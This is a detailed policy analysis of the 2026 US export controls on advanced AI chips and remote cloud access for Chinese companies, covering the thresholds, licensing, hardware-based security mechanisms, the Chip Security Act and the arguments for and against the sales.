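The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule, which the November rule repealed, would have let a company export more than twice as much without a licence. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Based on IFP's server figures, 758 H200s draw about 1 megawatt and 223 B300s draw less than half of that.

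Computing power within the limit is still useful to a Chinese developer. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with an aggregate TPP of about 32 million. Training it at the limit would have taken about 2.7 times as long, if the software used the chips equally well. The limit applies to the chips' combined speed, regardless of how long they are used, so a customer could use 700 H200s all year without reaching it but would exceed it by using 800 for a day.

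### Linked sites and separate customers

An operator has to count capacity across "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. If three linked sites each provide a Chinese company with 300 H200s, the total is 14.2 million TPP and the limit applies, though each site alone is well below it.

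According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule leaves open whether the operator must also add up separate Chinese customers. Ten start-ups that each rent 100 H200s have access to 1.6 million TPP each but 15.8 million together. The introduction to the rule refers to computing power supplied to "companies" in one place and to "an entity" in another. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the test as access for a single company. Until the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, answers the question, a cautious operator will add its customers together. A large public cloud that does so could exceed the limit through small customers alone.

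### What suppliers have to know about customers

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and US export rules treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. A chip seller therefore has to find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in China, Macau or another D:5 country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller has to resolve that doubt before shipping the chips.

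The checks extend to the customers' customers. The rule covers a rental to a Singaporean company, for example, if that company trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training, or provides models to a Chinese company. Read literally, the last condition could include a software firm that sells a Chinese client access to its chatbot. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to rewrite contracts so that they can see how tenants use the capacity.

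A supplier must also tell the recipient that a later change to restricted use would need authorisation. If an operator starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips stay in the same building under the same owner. This applies to whoever holds the chips, including a company that had no part in importing them. Building US chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the obligation.

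### The dispute over earlier rentals

BIS maintains that some rentals needed a licence before November. Its October 2023 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in a D:5 country or Macau. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says that this wording covers purchases on a Chinese company's behalf and chips in a data centre where such a company has remote use of more than 50% of the computing power. BIS adds that the rule has always covered these cases, and that companies in violation should report themselves.

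BIS's claim that it already had power over cloud access is difficult to reconcile with what it told companies for years. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) cites a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside the export rules. BIS reaffirmed that opinion in 2014. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud access, which Congress has not passed. BIS would have had less need of the bill if it had been confident it already had the power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable".

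BIS has an argument, since "for an entity" can naturally mean "on behalf of an entity". The 2009 opinion was also about selling a service, while the 2023 rule is about selling a chip. A supplier that ships chips to a Malaysian building knowing that one Chinese company will use nearly all of them is arguably exporting them for that company. The 50% figure is harder to defend, because nothing in the phrase "for an entity" suggests it.

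The two tests can give different answers for the same data centre. In the examples below, one Chinese company rents the H200s.

| H200s in the data centre | H200s the Chinese company uses | Aggregate TPP it can use | Share of the data centre | Over 12 million? | Over 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 7.9 million | 10% | No | No |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | 20% | Yes | No |
| 700 | 400 | 6.3 million | 57% | No | Yes |
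| 1,500 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | 67% | Yes | Yes |

If BIS's reading of the 2023 rule is right, staying below an aggregate TPP of 12 million is therefore not always enough. Meeting Nvidia's 51% condition is not enough either. An operator with 1,600 H200s could rent 49% of them to Chinese companies and still meet that condition, but those 784 chips would have an aggregate TPP of 12.4 million.

BIS's authority for the new control is also uncertain. WilmerHale questions whether the 2018 Act allows BIS to regulate the service of providing computing power, since the customer receives no goods, software or technology. BIS has a stronger legal case for new shipments, because it has long restricted exports to buyers who will put a product to a forbidden use. Its case is weaker for chips already installed, because it has to describe a change of tenant as a transfer. Operators may comply anyway, since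 they will want to buy the next generation of US chips.

### Licences and the 90-day period

BIS will review applications under the new control case by case, which doesn't guarantee approval but is more lenient than its policy for chips that Chinese companies buy abroad. Alibaba faces a presumption of denial if it wants H200s for its own data centre in Singapore. A Singaporean operator that wants to rent Alibaba the same chips, or much stronger Blackwell chips, gets case-by-case review. But if Alibaba would use more than half of the data centre, BIS's reading of the 2023 rule also applies.

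Data centres that provided a "significant" volume of computing power to Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Having an application in progress by then is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. The stated penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", which could range from a refused shipment to a place on a blacklist.

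Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, but they have to comply in the meantime. After comments close, BIS will have four weeks to change the rule before the deadline for existing operators.

### The exemption for recommender systems

A data centre can provide any amount of computing power for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. BIS says these functions don't pose the same threat to national security as other AI. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose video apps depend on recommendations, and to Alibaba's shopping sites.

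To qualify, a system must be designed and used only for recommendations. One that generates new text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify, even if it also recommends products. A shopping assistant that generates its answers to questions would presumably need a licence. The supplier must also report the customer, the aggregate TPP and its own checks to BIS.

Katten found a contradiction that affects operators already serving these systems. The text of the regulation exempts them, but the introduction says they need a licence after 90 days. The regulation should normally prevail over its introduction, but Katten advises operators to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

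### Countries with a higher risk of diversion

BIS also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. It says the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion happens when a chip sold lawfully to a buyer in one country ends up with someone who could not have bought it without a licence. Renting leaves the chip where it was sold, but the two concerns overlap because a country that imports many chips for foreign tenants also has more chips that could be diverted.

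Some advanced chips have reached Chinese users despite the controls. Besides the Blackwell rack in Shanghai, Tom's Hardware mentions B300s in a data centre used by the state-owned carrier China Telecom. The Vanguard USA relays a report that the US government has wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. These cases don't show how common diversion is. A licence requirement for a whole country also burdens operators with no Chinese tenants.

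Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that BIS will judge these applications case by case, considering how well the country controls exports and cooperates on enforcement. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, but their suppliers must report the transactions monthly. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips more easily than a Malaysian one. But the 12 million limit also applies to US-owned data centres abroad.

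The Commerce Department can add countries to the list. It also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia's trade minister had already said, before the rule came out, that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The United Arab Emirates has separate terms. In July 2026 BIS moved the country into a more favourable group for exports, partly because it is a US defence partner, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Exporting advanced chips there still requires a licence unless they are for an approved company. According to Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A*, the licence-free path in the July regulation covers only the weaker chips in 3A090.b. An approved company that wants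 an H200, which falls in 3A090.a, has to rely on BIS's statements in the regulation's introduction. The November rule kept both the licence requirement and the exception for approved companies.

### What Chinese companies can still rent

Chinese companies can still rent chips below the threshold if BIS's 50% test does not apply. The threshold applies to a data centre or a linked group, so the rule does not cap the total a Chinese company rents worldwide. The threshold limits training more than inference, because the chips in a training run must be connected to one another, while inference for different users can be split across sites. At the limit, 758 H200s are enough for 94 eight-chip servers, each able to hold a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits.

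Chips outside 3A090 and 4A090 do not count towards the 12 million, and suppliers do not need the new licences to send them to the five countries. Workstation cards such as the RTX PRO 5500 are exempt as long as they are outside those entries. BIS could still write to a supplier to require a licence for particular items, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. The new rule gives it that power for data centres specifically.

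The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review points out that chips installed there have not left the country, so BIS has no export to license. A Chinese company can therefore rent more than 12 million TPP from an operator in Texas without a licence under this rule, while the same rental in Thailand requires one. The difference may exist because the US government can more easily monitor and stop rentals on its own territory, but the Chinese customer gets the same computing power in both cases.

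### The effect on chip makers

Jefferies, an investment bank, forecast that the new restrictions would reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion. That equals 41% to 58% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 25 October, or 10% to 14% of a year's revenue at that rate. Even the lower figure is about 18 times the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China under licence in that quarter. If the forecast is roughly right, China's renting of computing power abroad had become far more important to Nvidia than sales to China.

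Nvidia replied that demand elsewhere would absorb the chips. This is plausible while the company has more orders than it can fill, because a chip that a Malaysian operator cannot buy can go to an American one. The main effect on Nvidia's accounts would then be a change in where its customers are. The reply is less convincing if supply catches up with demand, because Nvidia would then need the demand from Chinese tenants.

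Data-centre operators have less protection. A company that has built and financed a site in Malaysia for Chinese tenants cannot move it, and may need a licence even to replace its chips. Investing News Network reported that Nvidia had paused orders for advanced chips in South-East Asia, so some operators may be affected before the 90 days end.

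## Chips that limit their own use

The remaining way for a chip maker to sell to Chinese customers is to offer a full-speed chip with a built-in limit on how, where or for how long the buyer can use it. No current US rule makes such a chip easier to sell in China, although BIS raised the idea three years ago.

### What BIS asked for in 2023

In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked companies for technical ways to stop buyers from combining controlled chips in large numbers to train powerful AI models. Chips with such a limit could be exempt from 3A090. BIS's example was a product with up to 256 accelerators that exchange data quickly with one another but can send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte per second outside the group. It asked for designs that would be hard to get around, and for comments on their cost, timing and likely demand.

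BIS has not created the exemption, and the idea continued mainly in research. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, took the request as a sign of official interest. It urged the Commerce Department to give chip makers that build in security features better access to export markets, for example by relaxing the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. That December, CNAS (2024) proposed exempting chips with an agreed set of features from new restrictions. Neither proposal became a rule.

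### Fast links for a fixed group

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, the US research institute RAND has described "Fixed Set", a version of BIS's example. The maker gives each chip a list of the other chips in its group and a private key, which is a secret number stored in a protected part of the silicon. When two chips connect, each signs a message with its key and the other checks the signature against its list. If the signature matches, the link runs at full speed; otherwise, the chip slows it down.

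The limit of 1 gigabyte per second is very low. Each of DeepSeek's H800s could send 50 gigabytes per second to other servers, while in BIS's example all 256 chips would share 1 gigabyte per second. If two such groups together trained a model with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights, using 8 bits for each weight's change, one exchange of changes would take about 11 minutes. Conventional training makes such exchanges several times a minute. Limiting one direction is enough, because chips that train a model together have to both send and receive.

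The limit would hardly affect inference. A chatbot user who gets 50 tokens a second needs a few hundred bytes a second, so 1 gigabyte per second could carry answers to millions of people. Training would still be possible on a smaller scale. One group of 256 H800s would have needed eight times as long as DeepSeek's 2,048 to train V3, if the software used the chips equally well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests governments could export chips with limited networking to countries they would bar from buying normal ones.

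But a limit on the number of chips weakens as chips improve. A group of 256 B300s would have an aggregate TPP of about 15.4 million, almost half of what DeepSeek used for V3 and more than the 12 million threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access. BIS would have to shrink the group with each generation of chips or define it by aggregate TPP.

Developers are also learning to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have pretrained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small, but the method is improving and could eventually let a buyer link several groups despite the limit.

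Nvidia's data-centre chips already have the fast links inside each server. Nobody sells an AI chip that enforces the restriction, and Ansari rates it "speculative". Nobody has published an analysis of how low the limit must be to stop the largest training runs without blocking ordinary scientific computing.

### Checking location by timing signals

A chip can prove roughly where it is by replying quickly to a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

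Distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 17 milliseconds to travel there and back, and about 26 through optical fibre. A chip across the strait in Malaysia can reply to a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. A reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up, so a chip in China cannot appear to be in Malaysia. A slow network can raise a false alarm by making a chip seem further away than it is.

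This holds only while the key stays inside the chip. Someone who extracted it could leave a small device in Malaysia to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it is unclear whether current chips can withstand such physical attacks.

The method would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million in total over several years, according to an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that Ansari cites. It could justify easier licensing for Malaysia and the other countries where BIS now requires a licence for most buyers. The method shows the maker or BIS which chips have moved or stopped responding, but it does not stop smuggling on its own.

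Location verification would be much less useful for a chip sold legally to China. The chip is supposed to be there, and a measurement accurate only to within hundreds of kilometres cannot distinguish Alibaba's data centre from a military one in the same city. It also doesn't show who is renting the chip.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of this. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says it became generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a program that sends data to Nvidia. Nvidia can estimate a chip's location from network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the software can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. TecnoAndroid does not list that check for Hopper, the generation of the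 H200, which is the only Nvidia data-centre chip that Washington has been licensing for China.

The software was voluntary at first, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that a smuggler could decline to install it. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly made it a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in South-East Asia. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for refusing. That chip count is about a sixth of the number of H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

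A signed answer could also improve physical inspections. In a case brought in March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, that some of them went on to China, and that those involved used replica servers to deceive inspectors (Exame, *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático*, 2026). A replica has no key from Nvidia, so it could not give a valid signed answer.

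### Licences that run out

A renewable licence works like a software subscription. The chip contains a security module that checks for a current licence, signed by the maker or a regulator. The licence may cover a period of time or an amount of computation. When the licence runs out, the module slows or stops the chip until the owner obtains a new licence.

Under such a scheme, Washington could let a Chinese company have a strong chip for a year, then refuse to renew the licence if the company had resold the chip or given the military access to it. A smuggled chip would stop being useful once its licence ran out.

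A licence meant to stop inference would have to slow a chip's memory as well as its computing. RAND's version cuts an unlicensed chip to 1% of its computing performance, according to Ansari. An H200 would then have a TPP of about 158, a fifteenth of an H20's, but it could still write answers if its memory stayed fast. Running a model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits, it could compute about 141 tokens per second, while its memory can deliver at most 69 per second to a single user. That user would wait almost a minute for the chip to read an 8,000-token prompt, but would then get the answer at nearly the normal speed. Serving as many such conversations as its memory can hold, a licensed H200 could produce about 920 tokens per second in total, so the 99% cut in computing would reduce total output by about 85%.

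Several of the parts needed for chips that limit their own use already exist. Nvidia builds secret keys into each H100 at the factory, and the chip checks at startup that its internal software (firmware) is genuine. Intel's On Demand product lets customers unlock processor features with a licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal licence that a chipmaker could add to suitable existing chips through a firmware update, possibly within a year.

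Nobody has yet shown that a licence of this kind would resist an owner determined to remove it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls firmware licences on current chips "very unlikely to be secure against state actors", though security cameras and other ways of revealing tampering might help.

### Tampering, cost and time

CNAS acknowledges that chipmakers designed today's security features to keep out other users of a machine, and rarely to resist a well-funded owner who can take the chip apart. Ansari recounts how researchers repeatedly broke the protected areas that Intel built into its ordinary processors.

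*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) replies that the aim is to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not to achieve perfect security. This is a good answer if an attacker has to break each chip separately, because opening 10,000 packages without damaging them would be slow and expensive. But it is poor if the attacker finds a firmware flaw, since one program could then unlock every chip of that model.

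CNAS proposes starting with firmware licences, then making chips that show evidence of tampering, and only later trying to make them tamper-proof. Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone can inspect the chip. Inspection may be realistic in Malaysia, where Nvidia plans site visits, but the United States could hardly count on regular access to data centres in China. A chip for China would therefore need to be tamper-proof, which is the strongest and least mature form of protection.

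Off-switches would need little extra silicon. Ansari describes a design by the researcher Petrie that spreads 10,000 of them over a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion.

The delay is a bigger drawback than the expense. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate protection, and its researchers allowed another four years for the new chips to become widespread. A maker that started now would finish building the protection between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. By then Huawei's planned Ascend 960 may have matched the H200's computing power, and Chinese buyers may have less reason to accept a foreign chip that limits its own use. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests that BIS stagger its deadlines, because makers could introduce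 location checks with little delay, while secure versions of some other mechanisms may take years.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some of this. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the bill in the annual defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

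The bill is milder than its name suggests. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version does not force makers to add location tracking or remote shut-off, and lets the Commerce Department waive parts of the rules if they would harm US competitiveness. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that includes periodic on-site audits, so the department could accept audits and require none of the three mechanisms. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, sensibly objects that owners can prepare for inspections unless they are random or at very short notice. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

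The industry has given different accounts of whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia and AMD belong, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could track chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). He had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but less than three weeks later the company made its own tracking software compulsory for many customers.

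### Whether a limit would help sales

The industry association also fears that the bill would reduce chip makers' exports. Three security companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, disagreed in a letter to congressional leaders. They expected better verification to speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), which relays NBC. The companies develop location-tracking technology and acknowledged that they would benefit.

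Their argument is plausible for South-East Asia, where Washington's main worry is diversion. For China, it depends on a concession that nobody in Washington has made. The May 2025 text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) says that security mechanisms may allow "increased flexibility in export controls", but only in its introductory findings. The same defence package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which is meant to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Eastland mentions no exception for chips with built-in limits.

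Beijing might refuse such a chip anyway. In 2025 its internet regulator suspected Nvidia's H20 of containing backdoors. *Can New Tracking Software End the $160 Million Smuggling Crisis*, an article on the investor news site Parameter, reports that Beijing has also cautioned Nvidia about adding security vulnerabilities to its products. Nvidia is evidently aware of the problem, since it stresses that its tracking software cannot disable a chip and that customers can inspect the code.

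CNAS replies that these mechanisms need neither secret monitoring nor backdoors, because a chip can prove a fact about itself without revealing the user's data. This answers the worry about spying, but a renewable licence would still openly give a foreign company or government the power to slow down a Chinese data centre. Researchers have proposed that several countries share that power, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out the details.

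A fixed group of chips would be easier for Beijing to accept on this point, because the maker sets the limit at the factory and nobody outside needs to contact the chips afterwards. But the group would be good at inference and poor at large-scale training, and Beijing wants the reverse from foreign chips. A chip with a renewable licence could do large-scale training, but only while Washington kept renewing the licence.

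## Why the controls come in tiers, and who disputes them

The US rules of late 2026 fall between banning all AI chip sales to China and allowing them all, with limits that vary by chip, country, customer and quantity. A total ban would have cost Nvidia about $12 billion of H20 sales in 2024 alone, on SemiAnalysis's forecast, and left Chinese buyers with more money to spend on Huawei's chips. With no controls, Chinese developers could buy the same hardware as American ones, in any quantity they could pay for. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, writes that for years Democrats and Republicans thought restricting these chips was essential to keeping the United States ahead.

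### What each kind of limit is for

Per-chip limits focus enforcement on the hardware that matters most. Nvidia sells graphics cards to millions of people, too many for any agency to check, but only a few hundred companies buy chips by the thousand for large training runs. The weakness of per-chip limits is that a buyer can combine many permitted chips.

Limits by country deal with smuggling, because a chip sold in Japan is less likely to end up in Shenzhen than one sold in a country with a large re-export trade and few inspectors. But they also burden honest companies. Smugglers can also move to another country, which is presumably why BIS kept the power to add countries to its list of five.

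The same H200 can rank videos or help design a weapon, so the rules also depend on who will use it. They apply according to who owns the buyer, because a Chinese company can easily open a subsidiary in Singapore. But a customer may be unable to keep its promises. Chinese law requires companies to help the country's security services, and a licence condition that Alibaba accepts in good faith does not bind officials who might later ask for access.

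Quantity matters because a few hundred chips support research, while training the strongest models takes many thousands. The January 2026 rule caps China's supply of an old chip based on what US customers have bought, which protects the US's relative lead. The November 2026 rule's limit of 12 million aggregate TPP is meant to keep Chinese companies from renting large clusters.

| Buyer | Chip below the 3A090 limits | H200 or comparable | Blackwell or stronger | Limit on quantity |
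|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial company in mainland China | No licence | Licence, case by case | Licence, normally refused | For the H200 class, half of US shipments of the same chip |
| Chinese company's own data centre abroad | No licence | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused | None |
| Foreign data centre renting to Chinese companies | No licence | Licence, case by case | Licence, case by case | Licence needed above 12 million aggregate TPP |
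| Most other buyers in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | No licence | Licence, case by case | Licence, case by case | None |
| US-owned company in those five countries | No licence | Monthly reports | Monthly reports | 12 million for Chinese tenants |
| Buyer in a close ally such as Japan | No licence | No licence | No licence | 12 million for Chinese tenants |

The H20 is an exception in the first column because it is below the 3A090 limits but has needed a licence since the April 2025 letter. Exporters need to notify BIS before sending data-centre chips in the 3A090.b tier to China.

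The first column has no limit on quantity anywhere, which is a larger gap than it looks. Suppose Nvidia made 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards and sent them all to China. Their aggregate TPP would be 9.3 billion if each had the RTX 6000D's minimum TPP of 3,105, and 14.4 billion if each were at the limit for such cards. The 879,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 would have an aggregate TPP of 13.9 billion if they were all H200s. Each group would have a total memory bandwidth of about 4.2 billion gigabytes per second. The cards would be much harder to train on, but for inference Washington would be limiting the number of H200s while allowing unlimited sales of cards that are nearly equivalent in bulk.

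### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried a more systematic version of these tiers. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence worldwide for advanced chips and, for the first time, for the weights of advanced AI models. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes three groups of countries. Nineteen low-risk destinations could import chips almost freely, 25 embargoed ones, including China, could import almost none, and every other country could import up to a limit. Officials would also have considered "the security requirements agreed to by the recipient", as quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

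The caps would have restricted smuggling and renting without anyone having to identify who was doing it, because a data centre in Malaysia, for example, cannot resell or rent out chips that Malaysia never received. The drawback was that the rule treated many friendly countries as suspects.

They objected, as did parts of the industry. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate that the rule signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Nvidia and AMD argued that it might push some of those countries towards Chinese suppliers. The European Commission, which wanted unlimited access for all EU members, complained that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. Some AI companies supported the rule.

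On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. According to Swanson (2025), *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS gave much the same reasons as the critics, citing the regulatory burden, the harm to innovation and the resentment of partners in the second tier. It also promised a replacement, which took 18 months.

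The November 2026 rule repealed the Diffusion Rule with a note, according to The Vanguard USA, that it "has never been enforced". The new rule brings back narrower limits by country and by quantity. It requires licences for five countries instead of more than a hundred, and its quantity limit applies to what Chinese tenants use in a data centre, whereas the old one applied to a whole country's imports. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that US agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

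The 18 months without a replacement gave both sides some evidence. Middle-tier countries kept buying American chips, as the industry had hoped, but operators there rented so many of them to Chinese companies that Nvidia itself eventually required operators to get more than half of their business from other customers. The old caps were aimed at a real problem, though a cap on Poland would have done little to reduce these rentals.

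### Would the licensed chips add much?

Opponents of these sales argue that China has engineers, electricity and money but mainly lacks computing power. Representative Brian Mast, a Republican, has been one of the most outspoken opponents in Congress. When David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, backed criticism of Mast's export bill in January 2026, Mast replied that Sacks could advise the president to sell H200s to China but "I advise the opposite", according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP) made the most detailed case against H200 sales, citing the chip's advantage over Huawei's Ascend 910C and the unreliability of Huawei's software.

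How much the approved chips would add depends on how much computing power China already has. Published sales figures give a rough estimate. SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2024 and Nvidia's accounts for early 2025 imply sales of about 1.4 million H20s. For Huawei, Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes new controls, gives 572,000 accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026 and more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025. The table uses the midpoint of those two figures for the second half of 2025 and treats every Huawei chip as a 910C, with a TPP of about 12,000.

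| Chips | Number | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H20s, 2024 to April 2025 | 1.4 million | 3.3 billion |
| Huawei, first half of 2025 | 300,000 | 3.6 billion |
| Huawei, second half of 2025 (assumed) | 436,000 | 5.2 billion |
| Huawei, first half of 2026 | 572,000 | 6.9 billion |
| Total | 2.7 million | 19 billion |

Addition = 879,000 × 15,832 ÷ 19 billion ≈ 73%

This figure is probably too high, because the count leaves out A800s and H800s, smuggled chips, Huawei's sales before 2025, and everything from Cambricon and the internet companies' own designers. The count also errs in the other direction, because some of Huawei's chips must be weaker than the 910C. If the true total is twice the count, the approved chips would add about 37%. An addition of between a third and three-quarters is large for one set of licences. All 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to sell would have come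 to almost three times the count.

At its early 2026 pace, Huawei would ship about 1.14 million chips in the year, about 50% more than the leaked figure of 750,000. The approved chips would equal about a year of those shipments, and the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would equal about eight months.

The advocates of denial are right about the size of the approvals, but an approval doesn't mean the chips have been delivered. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October imply roughly 90,000 chips, which add about 7% to the count. At $27,000 each, 879,000 H200s would sell for about $24 billion, only about 20 days of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its current rate. Selling them would greatly help Chinese developers but still leave them far behind American ones.

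### Selling older chips to keep customers

The administration's supporters answer that strict licence terms can protect security without giving the market to Chinese competitors. They also count on the dependence on American technology that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of in 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated a related argument to Congress on 1 December. He said that keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market in which to build scale and improve its chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The columnist, who criticises Nvidia in the rest of the article, calls this the strongest argument against the hawks.

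The former congressman in Townhall cites satellite export controls as a precedent. In 1998 Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the munitions list, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. He voted for the change. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites with no American parts and advertising them as free of US arms rules, and the American industry suffered.

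The satellite comparison fits some chip controls better than others. The satellite rules applied to customers everywhere, and the rivals who benefited could buy the components and tools they needed outside the United States. That resembles the Diffusion Rule and gives some support to Microsoft's complaint. But Huawei cannot buy the best lithography machines or much high-bandwidth memory, so demand alone will not let it build as many chips as it could sell.

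The revenue argument has weakened. Overseas sales help American companies pay for research, as the same article points out, and China once supplied a quarter of Nvidia's revenue. But Nvidia's best quarter of licensed Hopper sales brought in 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, and losing those sales would hardly force it to cut its research budget.

Dependence is harder to test, because it would show up only over years. Chinese officials seem to believe the risk is real, since they have limited the H200 to training and tried to keep inference on Chinese chips. If they prevent Chinese companies from becoming dependent, the United States supplies computing power and gets little in return except the duty. But officials cannot easily stop engineers from preferring software they know, and Chinese companies have ordered millions of weak Nvidia cards when they could get nothing better from Nvidia.

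### Have reduced chips slowed Chinese chip makers?

Chinese chip makers did well while competing with Nvidia, although they should have done badly if the theory behind managed access is right. Nvidia sold about $1.9 billion of H20s a month in early 2025, yet Huawei shipped more than 300,000 accelerators in the first half of that year, and Cambricon's revenue rose more than fortyfold.

Huawei then shipped up to 90% more in the first half of 2026, when Nvidia was selling almost no data-centre chips in China. Opponents of the controls read this as proof that the controls helped Huawei. They may be right, but there are at least two other explanations. Chinese officials had been telling companies since mid-2025 to avoid the H20, and Chinese factories were adding capacity planned years before.

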